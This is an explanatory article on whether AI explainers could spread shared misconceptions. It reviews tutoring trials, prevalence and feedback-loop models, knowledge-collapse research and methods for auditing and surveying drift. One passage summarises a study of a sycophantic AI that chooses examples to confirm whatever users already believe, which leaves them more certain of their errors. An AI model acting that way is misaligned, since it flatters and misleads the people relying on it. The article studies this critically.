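School and university trials come closer to the everyday use of AI explainers. Three from 2026 reached quite different results.

In Sierra Leone, pupils used a tutor based on Google's Gemini in teacher-led lessons. After eight weeks, they scored 0.26 standard deviations higher in mathematics than the comparison group, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). That is more than a typical year's progress, and the stronger pupils gained most.

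*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found a much smaller effect in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The two-year randomised trial added Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, to daily remedial mathematics sessions. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises the results. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as with Khan Academy's exercises alone. The typical gain from human tutoring is 0.32 standard deviations. The median student used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, so the results reflect how rarely students asked for explanations more than how good the explanations were.

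The third trial, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026), covered courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

The trials differ in the students' age, the subject and the teacher's role, so they don't yield a single estimate of the effect of AI tutoring. Sierra Leone supports the opposing case as an example of AI improving on what pupils would otherwise have had, but it doesn't show that AI does this everywhere.

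Explanations may also have less influence than either side assumes. Asher and colleagues taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fences. After a mistake, some saw only the correct answer, some also got a general explanation, and some got an AI explanation of their particular error as well. The personalised explanations were no better than the general ones, and neither kind reliably beat the correct answer alone. A fourth group answered an AI tutor's questions, which were meant to guide them to the solution, and corrected 64% of their mistakes this way. They scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on similar problems than those who got explanations.

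This weakens the second premise, because people who learn little from an explanation won't absorb much of its flaw. But it also suggests that a tutor that leads students to a conclusion step by step would be the more serious source of misconceptions, because it teaches more and people hold on more firmly to false beliefs when they have worked out the reasons themselves.

None of the three tutoring trials shows which misconceptions students gained or lost. A class's average score could rise by four questions, a clear gain, even if every student started getting the same question wrong. Grades are even less informative because they also reflect attendance and effort.

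### Better on average, worse on some concepts

Whether AI makes a given misconception more or less common depends on what it replaces. Suppose that a share $e_A$ of AI explanations of a concept contain the flaw, and that a share $u_A$ of the people who read a flawed one come to reason by it. Let $e_S$ and $u_S$ be the same shares for the teacher, textbook or website that those people would otherwise have used. Then a switch to AI spreads the misconception only if

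$$e_A\,u_A > e_S\,u_S$$

The answer can differ between concepts. For learning styles, $e_S$ is very high, so even mediocre AI would be an improvement, at least when someone asks about them directly. AI would have to be almost perfect to improve understanding of the circulation of the blood, where $e_S$ is close to zero. A flawed AI explanation could also do more harm than an equally flawed textbook if people find a tailored answer more convincing, which would make $u_A$ larger than $u_S$.

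Students' average understanding can improve even as they come to share a new error. Imagine 1,000 students who learn 100 concepts and believe whatever they read. Each student's textbook gets five concepts wrong, but the errors are spread evenly across the concepts, so each concept is misexplained to 50 students. If the students instead learn from an AI explainer that always gets the same two concepts wrong, each student learns fewer errors, but all 1,000 misunderstand those two concepts.

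| | Textbooks | AI explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average exam score | 95% | 98% |
| Students wrong about each of 98 concepts | 50 | 0 |
| Students wrong about each of the other two | 50 | 1,000 |

The students who use AI know more, and a school that looked at exam scores would be right to prefer AI. But these students all share the same two errors, so none of them can correct the others. Almost any classmate could correct a student who learned something false from a textbook. If the exam's answer key came from the same AI, it would contain the same two errors, and the AI group would score 100%.

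Real textbooks are less independent than these, since psychology textbooks make nearly identical mistakes about *p*-values, and real AI explanations vary more. To find out which side of the inequality a concept falls on, researchers would have to grade both AI explanations of it and the sources they replace, then test what readers of each believe. For most concepts, nobody has done either. The comparison also changes when the alternative to AI is no explanation. Someone who would otherwise have known nothing about how a wing works has more to gain from an AI explainer than a student with a good physics teacher, but is also less likely to notice when it is wrong.

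## How individual errors could accumulate across a population

The fifth premise is that people acquire a misconception faster than they lose it. Nobody has measured both rates for a misconception that comes from AI, so most of the work on this premise is mathematical modeling. A model can show which assumptions would lead to drift and which would prevent it, but not which are true.

### A yearly balance

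Suppose that each year a share $a$ of the people without a misconception acquire it, and a share $c$ of those who have it lose it. They may learn better, or they may retire and make way for newcomers who never had it. If $x$ is the share of the group with the misconception, then a year later the share is

$$x + a(1-x) - cx$$

This stops changing when gains equal losses, which happens at

$$x = \frac{a}{a+c}$$

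The group ends up at this level wherever it started, and the remaining gap shrinks by a fraction $a+c$ each year.

For an illustration, imagine a profession in which half the members study a certain concept with an AI explainer each year. Of those who get a flawed explanation, 60% come to reason by it. If 7% of the explanations contain the flaw, then $a = 0.5 \times 0.07 \times 0.6 = 0.021$. If 5% of those with the misconception lose it each year, its prevalence tends to 0.021/0.071, or about 30%. The following table varies the flaw rate and the speed of correction:

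| Share of explanations with the flaw | 1% lose it each year | 5% lose it each year | 20% lose it each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 68% | 30% | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 64% | 31% |
| 90% | 96% | 84% | 57% |

All these inputs are invented. The 7% matches the rate in the Munich statistics exam, but that rate covered many different errors, while this one is for a single flaw. The 60% uptake is also a high guess, since only about a third of the people in the tissue experiments seemed to adopt the AI's false rule. The table is useful for showing that correction matters as much as accuracy. With fast correction, a source that is wrong 30% of the time leaves about as many people misinformed as one that is wrong 7% of the time with moderate correction.

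The same AI can cause drift in either direction, depending on the source it replaces. Suppose the profession's older source had the flaw 30% of the time, and prevalence had settled at 64%. If everyone who used that source switched to an AI that has the flaw 7% of the time, prevalence would fall to 46% after ten years, on its way to 30%. If the older source had always been right, prevalence would rise from zero to 15% in those ten years. Both changes are slow because the remaining gap between prevalence and 30% shrinks by only 7.1% a year, so closing two-thirds of it takes about 15 years.

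The distribution of errors also matters. An AI explainer could be wrong 7% of the time about each of 100 concepts, or always wrong about seven of them and never about the rest. In the first case, 30% of the profession would end up wrong about each concept. In the second, 86% would be wrong about the seven, an average of 6% across all 100 concepts. Concentrated errors produce fewer misconceptions in total because many of the flawed explanations reach people who already have the misconception. But a misconception shared by 86% of a profession is much harder to correct than one shared by 30%, and keeping $c$ fixed leaves this out of the calculation.

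It leaves out two other effects, which work in opposite directions. A correct explanation prevents the misconception, but it may also correct someone who already has it. If it does so 20% of the time, the AI that is right 93% of the time adds 9.3 percentage points to the yearly rate at which people lose the misconception, and prevalence falls from 30% to 13%. An AI that has the flaw 90% of the time corrects hardly anyone, and prevalence stays above 80%.

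People who have a misconception also teach it to others, as psychology lecturers did with the *p*-value gloss. Suppose people acquire the misconception at a yearly rate of 2.1% when nobody else in the profession has it, and this rate rises linearly with prevalence to 7.1% when everybody else has it. Prevalence then tends to 47% instead of 30%, although the AI is no less accurate.

### How a loop could create false certainty

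AI models can also learn from the people they teach, because the human writing and ratings in their training data may reflect what earlier models told people. A model that searches the web can pick up its own claims even without new training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and builds an article on it. Software that detects AI-generated text wouldn't flag the article, because a person wrote it, but the model could later find its own answer there when searching the web.

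Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modeled such a loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. One AI and $N-1$ people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, everyone makes a new measurement with some random error. Each person's private belief is the average of their own measurements, and their overall belief combines this average with what the AI tells them. The AI in turn forms its overall belief from everyone else's.

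Each belief has a precision, which is the inverse of its variance and measures how certain its holder is. After $t$ rounds, a private belief has precision $p_t$, which grows in proportion to $t$. When the AI hears a person's overall belief, it multiplies the stated precision by $\lambda_1$, its trust in that person. People multiply the AI's stated precision by $\lambda_2$. If $A_t$ is the AI's overall precision and $H_t$ is each person's, then

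$$A_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1 H_t \qquad\qquad H_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2 A_t$$

The mistake is in the addition. Adding precisions is correct only for independent evidence, but the AI's belief already contains each person's own. Putting the first equation into the second shows what happens two rounds later:

$$H_{t+2} = p_{t+2} + \lambda_2\, p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\, H_t$$

The last term is the group's old certainty, counted again as if it were new evidence. If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is below 1, the effect of this recounting fades and new measurements dominate. If it is above 1, certainty grows exponentially while evidence grows only in proportion to time, so new evidence soon counts for almost nothing. The result is lock-in, a state in which a group is so confident that contrary evidence no longer changes its beliefs.

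A small change in trust can determine whether the group keeps learning. With $N = 101$, there are 100 people. If trust is 0.09 in both directions, the product is $100 \times 0.09^2 = 0.81$, and beliefs converge on the truth. If trust is 0.11, the product is 1.21, and certainty eventually grows by 10% per round (the square root of 1.21 is 1.1). Under these equations, after about 47 rounds each person claims more certainty than all the measurements the whole group has ever made could justify.

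The theorem is printed with the wrong symbol. In the printed version, $\hat\mu_{i,t}$ has no chance of converging on the truth above the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues define $\hat\mu_{i,t}$ as a person's private average, which contains only that person's own measurements and so converges on the truth whatever the AI does. The result makes sense only for the person's overall belief, $\hat\nu_{i,t}$, which is the quantity used in the appendix proof.

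Even with this correction, the theorem is weaker than "lock-in to a false belief" suggests. It shows that the overall belief will not settle *exactly* on the truth, but not that it will be far off. In the example with trust of 0.11, each round of measurements ends up counting about 9% less than the round before. The group's final estimate is then about as good as the average of 1,300 independent measurements, so although the group is extremely overconfident, its typical error is only about 3% of the error in a single measurement.

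The loop does harm when the early evidence is biased in the same direction for everyone. Suppose a group first learns about lift from teachers who all give the equal-transit account, and only later sees smoke flowing over a wing, which contradicts it. A group below the threshold would gradually change its mind, but a group above it would already be too certain to do so. Stronger trust makes this worse because the group becomes certain on even less evidence.

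Whether a group crosses the threshold also depends heavily on how trust changes with group size. With a billion users, the product exceeds 1 even if each side gives the other's certainty a weight of only 0.0001. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each member of a large group less. If training in effect averages users' beliefs, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the product is just $\lambda_2$, so lock-in requires people to give the AI's certainty more than full weight. Nobody has measured $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ for a real AI system, so nobody knows which side of the threshold real groups are on.

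### Simulated groups and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to test whether beliefs in ordinary language would behave like the equations. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In every round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, whose only information was the group's opinions. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics converged and ended near one extreme.

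Part of this result may come from the instructions. The researchers told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, and that they should take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex, which would push them towards an extreme. The topics were also matters of opinion, so the simulation shows that views converged, but not that they converged on something false. The group also received no new evidence that could have contradicted it.

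Groups of AI models may also be a poor substitute for groups of people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants revised each other's stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and models kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. Another experiment it cites found preliminary signs that opinions end up less polarised in mixed groups.

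Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

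If the loop narrows what people think, diversity should fall over time. The diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The diversity of all concepts fell in both groups.

They also tested whether the trend bent downwards when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one. It did on all three dates for which they had data. Other measures of diversity mostly agreed for two of the dates but gave mixed results for the third. In an analysis of the most active users that controlled for user identity, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure's *p*-value was .07.

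Three dates is a small sample, and anything else that changed at the same time as the version could have affected the trend. For instance, a new version might be better at some tasks and lead people to use it for those. Qiu and colleagues say that they don't know why diversity fell and call the evidence early-stage. WildChat also records what people talked about, not what they believed or whether it was true. The range of topics a group discusses can narrow or stay the same whether or not the group acquires a misconception.

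### Evidence from outside the loop

The obvious reply to the lock-in argument is that AI models learn from their users but also from experiments, measurements and computer-checked proofs, which don't become less reliable when people believe something false. Qiu and colleagues mention such sources, along with human fact-checking, as forces that work against lock-in.

In their equations, though, a steady supply of good measurements would not prevent lock-in above the threshold, because the echo grows exponentially and soon outweighs any fixed number of new measurements per round. Independent evidence could still prevent it in two ways. A checked proof has no random error, so it settles a question however confident the group is. And if developers train a model on independent evidence *instead of* users' beliefs, $\lambda_1$ falls, perhaps below the threshold.

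This reply is strong for the misconceptions discussed so far, because independent evidence contradicts each of them. Smoke in a wind tunnel refutes the equal-transit account, and a short computer simulation can count how many significant results are false. But that evidence already existed when textbooks and teachers were repeating the errors. It helps only if a model gives it more weight than the far more numerous texts that repeat them.

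A model could also try to recognise repetition by tracking where reports come from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests such a method in a simulation. In each round, a model receives a report derived from an AI, and then one to three simulated people pass it on, with more doing so when trust is higher. Three rounds add no new evidence, so an ideal model would end no more confident than it began. The method reduced the average number of people who passed the reports on from 5.4 to 4.5 with one model and from 5.0 to 4.3 with another. The smallest possible number was three, so the method removed only part of the excess. Tracking sources is presumably harder outside a simulation, where the writer of an article about films may not say that the list came from ChatGPT.

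Users can also become falsely certain through their own conversations with an AI, without any contact with each other. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers an AI that chooses its examples to fit whatever hypothesis the user states. The users reason correctly, except that they assume the examples are a fair sample of the world. If 30% of them start with a misconception, about 30% will still have it after any number of conversations, because the examples reinforce the view each user already holds. Each user also becomes more certain, which makes the misconception harder to correct.

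### Fast retraining and a single source

Frequent updates let a developer correct a model within months, while correcting a textbook may take years, but they could also do harm. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one way this could happen in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. In their model, each person starts with one piece of evidence about an unknown quantity and then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to. An AI trains on the group's current beliefs and reports a summary, which people include in their averages.

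Beliefs in such a group always converge, but some people's evidence may count too much. Suppose two-thirds of the group belong to a majority and one-third to a minority, and ties within each part are ten times as likely as ties between them. Without any AI, the majority's evidence gets about 78% of the weight, because its members mostly hear each other's views. An AI trained more heavily on the minority's beliefs could offset this, but it could also overshoot.

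The main result is that if the AI updates slowly, some choices of training weights will improve the group's beliefs even when the designer doesn't know exactly how divided the group is or how much its members rely on the AI. These choices work across the whole range of possibilities. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, practically no choice does. A fast AI can still help a particular group, but the designer can't be sure that it will.

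Correcting an AI is still useful as soon as the correction is ready, because it brings in information from outside the group, as when a developer learns that the AI explains lift wrongly and fixes it. Frequent retraining on users' opinions, by contrast, mostly feeds those opinions back to them. In the model of Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, nobody receives any evidence after the start, so each update can contain only what people already believe.

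They also compare a single AI with several specialised ones. Beliefs about every topic are better than with no AI if each topic has its own AI, which trains on the people who know the topic and is trusted more by them than by others. Replacing these specialised AIs with a single one makes beliefs about at least one topic worse. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since a specialised AI that trained on the wrong people would have no such advantage. It is still a reason to worry, in addition to the errors that different models share, when students of every subject use the same few chatbots.

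### When accurate advice discourages learning

Shared knowledge could decline even if AI tells people nothing false, because its advice could be so good that they stop learning. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In their model, good decisions require both general and specific knowledge, and specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work as well as what the patient's symptoms are.

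People acquire knowledge that solves their own problem and knowledge that is useful to others through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and also learns something that could help others. The programmer does the work to get the fix, and the benefit to others doesn't affect how hard they work. If an AI supplies the fix, the programmer has less reason to make the effort, and without it they don't learn what could have helped others.

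General knowledge needs this effort because it goes out of date as new diseases, treatments and technologies appear. If $X_t$ is the precision of a community's general knowledge, $E_t$ the total effort its members put into learning, $k$ the amount that each unit of effort adds and $d$ the rate at which the world changes, then

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + kE_t} + d$$

When $X$ is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to $X^2$. The effort people choose to make also falls with $X$, in proportion to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$, because specific knowledge is worth less when general knowledge is poor. Here $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%.

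Whether knowledge can collapse depends on these two powers of $X$. Suppose general knowledge is already low and then halves, so that maintaining it takes a quarter as much effort as before. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, people make half as much effort as before, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If $\varepsilon$ is 6, they make only an eighth as much, and knowledge keeps falling. The threshold is $\varepsilon = 4$, at which a 10% fall in the reward for learning makes people learn about a third less.

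Below that line, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't leave a community stuck with none. Above it, a community can end up with either a lot of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate AI then raises the amount a community must start with to avoid losing it all, and past a certain accuracy every community loses it all. Welfare rises as AI improves and then falls, because past some point better advice is worth less than the knowledge it displaces.

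Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar conclude that a regulator might want to limit the accuracy of AI advice. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help, which is a much easier policy to defend. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of their paper, adds that mandatory training in a profession makes people's effort less responsive, so AI erodes shared knowledge there without eliminating it.

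### Is the collapse model realistic?

The model's conclusion depends mainly on the elasticity of effort, which the paper doesn't estimate. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that it must vary widely between fields. Physicians, lawyers and engineers keep learning because of licences, liability and reputation, while people who learn only to get a task done may stop when AI does the task. An elasticity above 4 would be a very strong response, so the trap seems more likely for casual learners than for professionals.

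The best evidence of falling effort comes from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may still be doing the same reasoning in private chats or inside companies. In that case, the knowledge still exists, but fewer people can use it.

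Critics also object that the model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, clearly has. AI could also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a programmer's fix into documentation or a doctor's difficult case into a published report.

This objection is partly misplaced, because Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider both possibilities in extensions to their model. In one, AI contributes a fixed amount of new, verified knowledge each period, as it can in games or mathematics, where a computer can check the results. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. In another, AI becomes better at pooling people's knowledge as its advice becomes more accurate. General knowledge still disappears eventually if this improvement is slow enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether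 AI's contributions will grow fast enough to make up for the human effort it displaces.

AI systems may well be able to find new knowledge without people in mathematics and protein science. It is less clear that they can when the knowledge depends on someone noticing a problem at work and telling others, for example that a common treatment fails in a certain kind of patient. No computer can check such a claim automatically, and an AI can't learn it until somebody records it.

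### When AI leaves out rare knowledge

An earlier model, in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), concerns knowledge that is easy to overlook. It represents the truth about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 simulated people can each pay for a sample from the whole curve or buy a cheaper one from an AI that covers only the middle. The public's picture of the curve is based on the 100 most recent samples, and people are rewarded for moving that picture closer to the truth.

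If AI samples cost the same as full ones, the public's picture ends up 0.09 from the truth, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A 20% discount on AI samples raises the distance to 0.22, and a 50% discount raises it to 0.40. Peterson describes the last figure as 3.2 times further from the truth than without a discount, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

These results assume that the AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which is about half the curve. If it omits only what lies beyond two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. The loss also grows from one generation to the next only if each generation assumes that the previous one's knowledge was complete. If people quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable, they will seek it out, which limits the damage.

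The AI Peterson describes never gives a false answer, but its answers can be incomplete. The Decoder quotes his example of someone who asks what causes inflation and is told only "monetary policy". That answer is defensible, but it leaves out other schools of economic thought, and a person who hears nothing else may come to think there are none.

### How less learning slows correction

The spread of false explanations differs from both kinds of knowledge collapse because people who have a misconception feel no gap in their knowledge. In the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, people end up ignorant, but they know how uncertain they are. In Peterson's model, they know the centre of a subject but not its edges. A community could lose most of its general knowledge without sharing any misconceptions.

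Both models still matter for drift, because people need the knowledge these models describe to correct errors. To notice that an explanation of lift is wrong, someone has to understand air flow well enough to question it, and that understanding takes effort that good advice discourages. AI summaries also often omit rare knowledge, such as the cases where a flawed explanation fails, like a field where few hypotheses are true. People may also check AI's work less. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses game theory to argue that people who each sensibly leave work to AI can collectively settle into poor checking habits that are then hard to abandon.

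Even if the share of explanations containing the flaw stays at 7%, the yearly balance changes considerably when people lose the misconception at 2.5% a year instead of 5%. Its long-run prevalence would then be 46% instead of 30%.

Long-run prevalence depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $c$. If AI explanations become half as likely to contain a misconception and people also become half as likely to correct it, the two changes cancel out, and 30% of the profession still ends up with it. Forecasts of drift therefore need estimates of both rates, and the error rate of AI models helps estimate only $a$.

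## How slow drift could be detected

To detect drift, researchers would have to track for years both how AI systems explain a concept and what people believe about it when they have no AI to ask. Each measure below covers part of the problem.

### Auditing the explanations

The simplest measure is to ask every new model the same questions and grade the answers. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) does this for Australian clinical rules, such as which groups get funded vaccines and at what age. It has 142 questions. Among the 28 models tested between July and October 2026, accuracy without access to the rules ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%.

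Several features of the test would suit an audit for drift. Answers have to match a key exactly, so no AI model grades them. Epstein keeps 112 questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. Each key has a date and a quotation from its source, and a program checks that the source still contains the quotation. Even so, one key, on acute rheumatic fever, didn't match the current guideline and needed correcting.

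On a few questions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health, models wrongly gave the rule for the general population, an older rule or another country's rule. These errors have a direction, which a count of right answers wouldn't reveal. But *AusClinBench* grades short answers, and a model can explain a correct answer wrongly, as GPT-4 did in the Munich statistics exam. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports a similar problem with news, where chatbots got facts right but failed on context.

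An audit for drift therefore needs people to grade whole explanations, and graders differ. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) adjusts for who reviewed each conversation, to separate changes in an AI system from differences between reviewers. After that adjustment, only one of nine kinds of fault showed a trend that survived the strictest correction for multiple tests. Auditors can also mix old explanations in with the new ones and hide the dates. If the graders have become stricter, the old explanations will also score worse than they did originally.

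Auditors can't assume that an old result holds for a new model. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, gave three generations of four families of small open models the same 200 questions from each of five tests. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points between generations, compared with about 2 points expected from chance, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scores fell by an average of 3.1 points per generation, but a single drop in the Qwen family, from 51.3% to 24.7%, accounts for the whole decline. None of these models is close to the leading ones, so the study is better evidence for retesting new models than for any general trend.

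Each question also needs several wordings, because an audit that uses only one can miss errors that another would reveal. Gapminder's *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes a test of 365 questions about the state of the world, each in 108 versions. One question is what share of the world's waste North America generates. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose 42% when told the answer was for a museum poster, but gave the correct 14% when asked to set out its reasoning in steps.

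Answers can also change between releases, because many chatbots search for documents before they reply. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) recommends checking a new collection of documents as carefully as a new model, and repeating each question to separate real changes from ordinary variation. Accuracy can also differ by language. Stanford HAI reports that six chatbots audited on the day's news averaged 79.3% accuracy in Hindi, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five regional services. Hindi speakers could be acquiring misconceptions that an English audit would miss.

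### Testing people without AI

Even a good audit tests only the first premise, that AI explanations contain systematic flaws. To find out what people believe, researchers have to ask them the same questions each time, without letting them use AI. A study of 27,000 Chinese students, described in The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), found that AI use raised homework scores but led to significantly worse exam results. Homework scores would therefore have been a misleading measure of what those students knew.

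The questions should also distinguish a misconception from ignorance, as a concept inventory does. A misconception can show up as scores worse than random guessing. In 2017, Gapminder surveyed the public in 14 rich countries, asking 12 questions with three options each. People who simply didn't know the answers would have averaged four right by guessing, but respondents averaged 2.2. About 15% got every question wrong, which fewer than 1% would do by guessing.

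### Comparing wrong answers

A group can acquire a misconception while its average score stays the same. Suppose that 30% of people answer a question wrongly both before and after they start using AI. Before, a third of those people choose the wrong option that the AI favours, and afterwards two-thirds do:

| Answer | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 70% |
| The AI's favourite wrong option | 10% | 20% |
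| Other wrong options | 20% | 10% |

The misconception has become twice as common, but anyone who tracked only the score would see no change. The increase is large enough that surveying about 200 people each time would reliably detect it.

Liu and colleagues found that models tend to make the same mistakes as people, which weakens the comparison. If a common wrong answer becomes more common, the cause may be the AI, or it may be a popular textbook or video. The most useful questions are therefore those on which the AI most often gives a wrong answer that few people chose before. If a new model most often gives a different wrong answer, people who learn from it should start to choose that one instead, which offers a further test.

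Leading models now answer many multiple-choice questions correctly, so there may be no wrong option that they tend to choose. For those questions, researchers would have to read the models' explanations, identify the flaw and write a wrong option that someone misled by it would choose.

### Forecasters and language models

One study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), has looked for the AI's pattern of errors in people over several years. It used Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. In 2025, three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) estimated probabilities for questions whose answers were already known. Spiro then calculated how far the forecasts in each of five subjects were too high or too low on average.

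These averages form a profile, which Spiro calls a fingerprint. If forecasters were absorbing the models' errors, their own profile should have become more like the models' after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The figures below are in percentage points, and a positive number means that forecasts were too high:

| Subject | Models | People before ChatGPT | People after ChatGPT | Questions after ChatGPT |
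|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 | 11 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 | 19 |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 | 6 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 | 15 |
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 | 8 |

The correlation between the two profiles was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro concludes from the first figure that the models inherited human biases from their training data. He gives three possible explanations for the fall: forecasters may have noticed the models' biases and corrected for them, the later questions may have been different, or the change may be due to chance.

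Chance is enough to explain the fall. Each correlation comes from only five points, and the standard 95% confidence intervals are −0.04 to 0.99 for the first and −0.93 to 0.80 for the second. Spiro's own test of the change gives *p* = .92. Without technology, which has only eight later questions, the correlations are 0.55 and 0.41, so little of the fall remains.

The high correlation before ChatGPT may also reflect chance rather than inherited bias. A forecast's error depends partly on the outcome, so if unusually few of the technology events happened, everyone's forecasts for technology will look too high, whether or not people and models think alike. The models' profile seems to combine questions from both periods, and about three-quarters of those questions come from the earlier one. Chance outcomes would therefore raise the correlation before ChatGPT much more than the correlation after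 it.

The same problem affects another of the study's findings, an average correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors. If two forecasters each pick a random probability between 30% and 70% for every question, both will be too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.95, even though neither forecaster influenced the other. Comparing which wrong options people choose on a multiple-choice test avoids this problem, because two people who are both wrong can still choose different options.

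Spiro also followed 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. After adjusting for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved about 0.2 points towards the models for a gap of 10 points between them, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.7. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The second reading also came as early as February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for about two months and ran on an older model than those in the study.

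Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to defer to AI, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. So the study didn't find drift, but it also didn't give strong evidence against it. Spiro suggests repeating the study with less expert forecasters and giving AI assistance to a random subset of them.

### How many people a survey needs

Small surveys can't detect slow changes. To compare two surveys of $n$ different people each, with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need roughly

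$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The squared difference in the denominator makes small changes expensive, because halving the change roughly quadruples the sample. For a misconception that starts at 20% and spreads by two percentage points a year, the formula gives:

| Years since the first survey | Share with the misconception | People needed in each survey |
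|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 6,500 |
| 2 | 24% | 1,700 |
| 3 | 26% | 770 |
| 4 | 28% | 440 |
| 5 | 30% | 290 |

A yearly survey of 290 people would have about a 9% chance of detecting the change after one year, and the chance would reach 80% only after five years. By then, the number of people with the misconception would have grown by half. Fitting a trend to all six surveys, instead of comparing the first with the last, would raise the chance to about 90%.

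Real surveys usually need more people than this. Pupils in the same class share a teacher, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 pupils from different schools. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' answers, the required sample rises from 6,500 to about 22,000. Testing many concepts also leads to false alarms. Of 100 concepts that haven't changed, about five will appear to have changed. Keeping the risk of any false alarm across all 100 at 5% would require a sample about 2.4 times as large.

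Researchers can save effort by surveying people only on concepts that AI explanations consistently get wrong. If an audit found ten such concepts, a large survey of those ten would be more useful than a small survey of everything, but it would miss any misconception that the audit had missed.

### Planting known errors

A developer could estimate what share of flaws users notice by inserting known errors into some explanations and counting how many of them users report. Suppose users report 50 of 200 planted errors, or 25%, and also report 40 real errors. If they report both kinds at the same rate, there were about 160 real errors, of which about 120 went unreported.

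The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of mistyped digits but only 31% of figures that broke a rule. If the planted errors were like the mistyped digits and the real errors were like the broken rules, the 40 reports would give an estimate of about 49 real errors when there were actually about 129. The planted errors therefore have to be as subtle as the real ones, which requires knowing what the real ones look like.

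Planting subtle errors is also hard to do ethically because, as in the warehouse experiments, a correction may not undo the harm. Researchers could correct each error before anyone acts on it, or plant errors about invented subjects, though people may be less careful with those than with their own work.

Beck and colleagues and Li and colleagues both planted errors, but their participants knew they were in a study. No published study appears to have planted errors in a chatbot's answers to ordinary users. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) plants defects such as blank answers in the records of past conversations, to test an automated monitor rather than users. The monitor's rules also needed checking, because 87% of one rule's matches were mistakes. That rule searched for requests to speak to a human, but it matched the Chinese characters 人工, which also begin the word for artificial intelligence.

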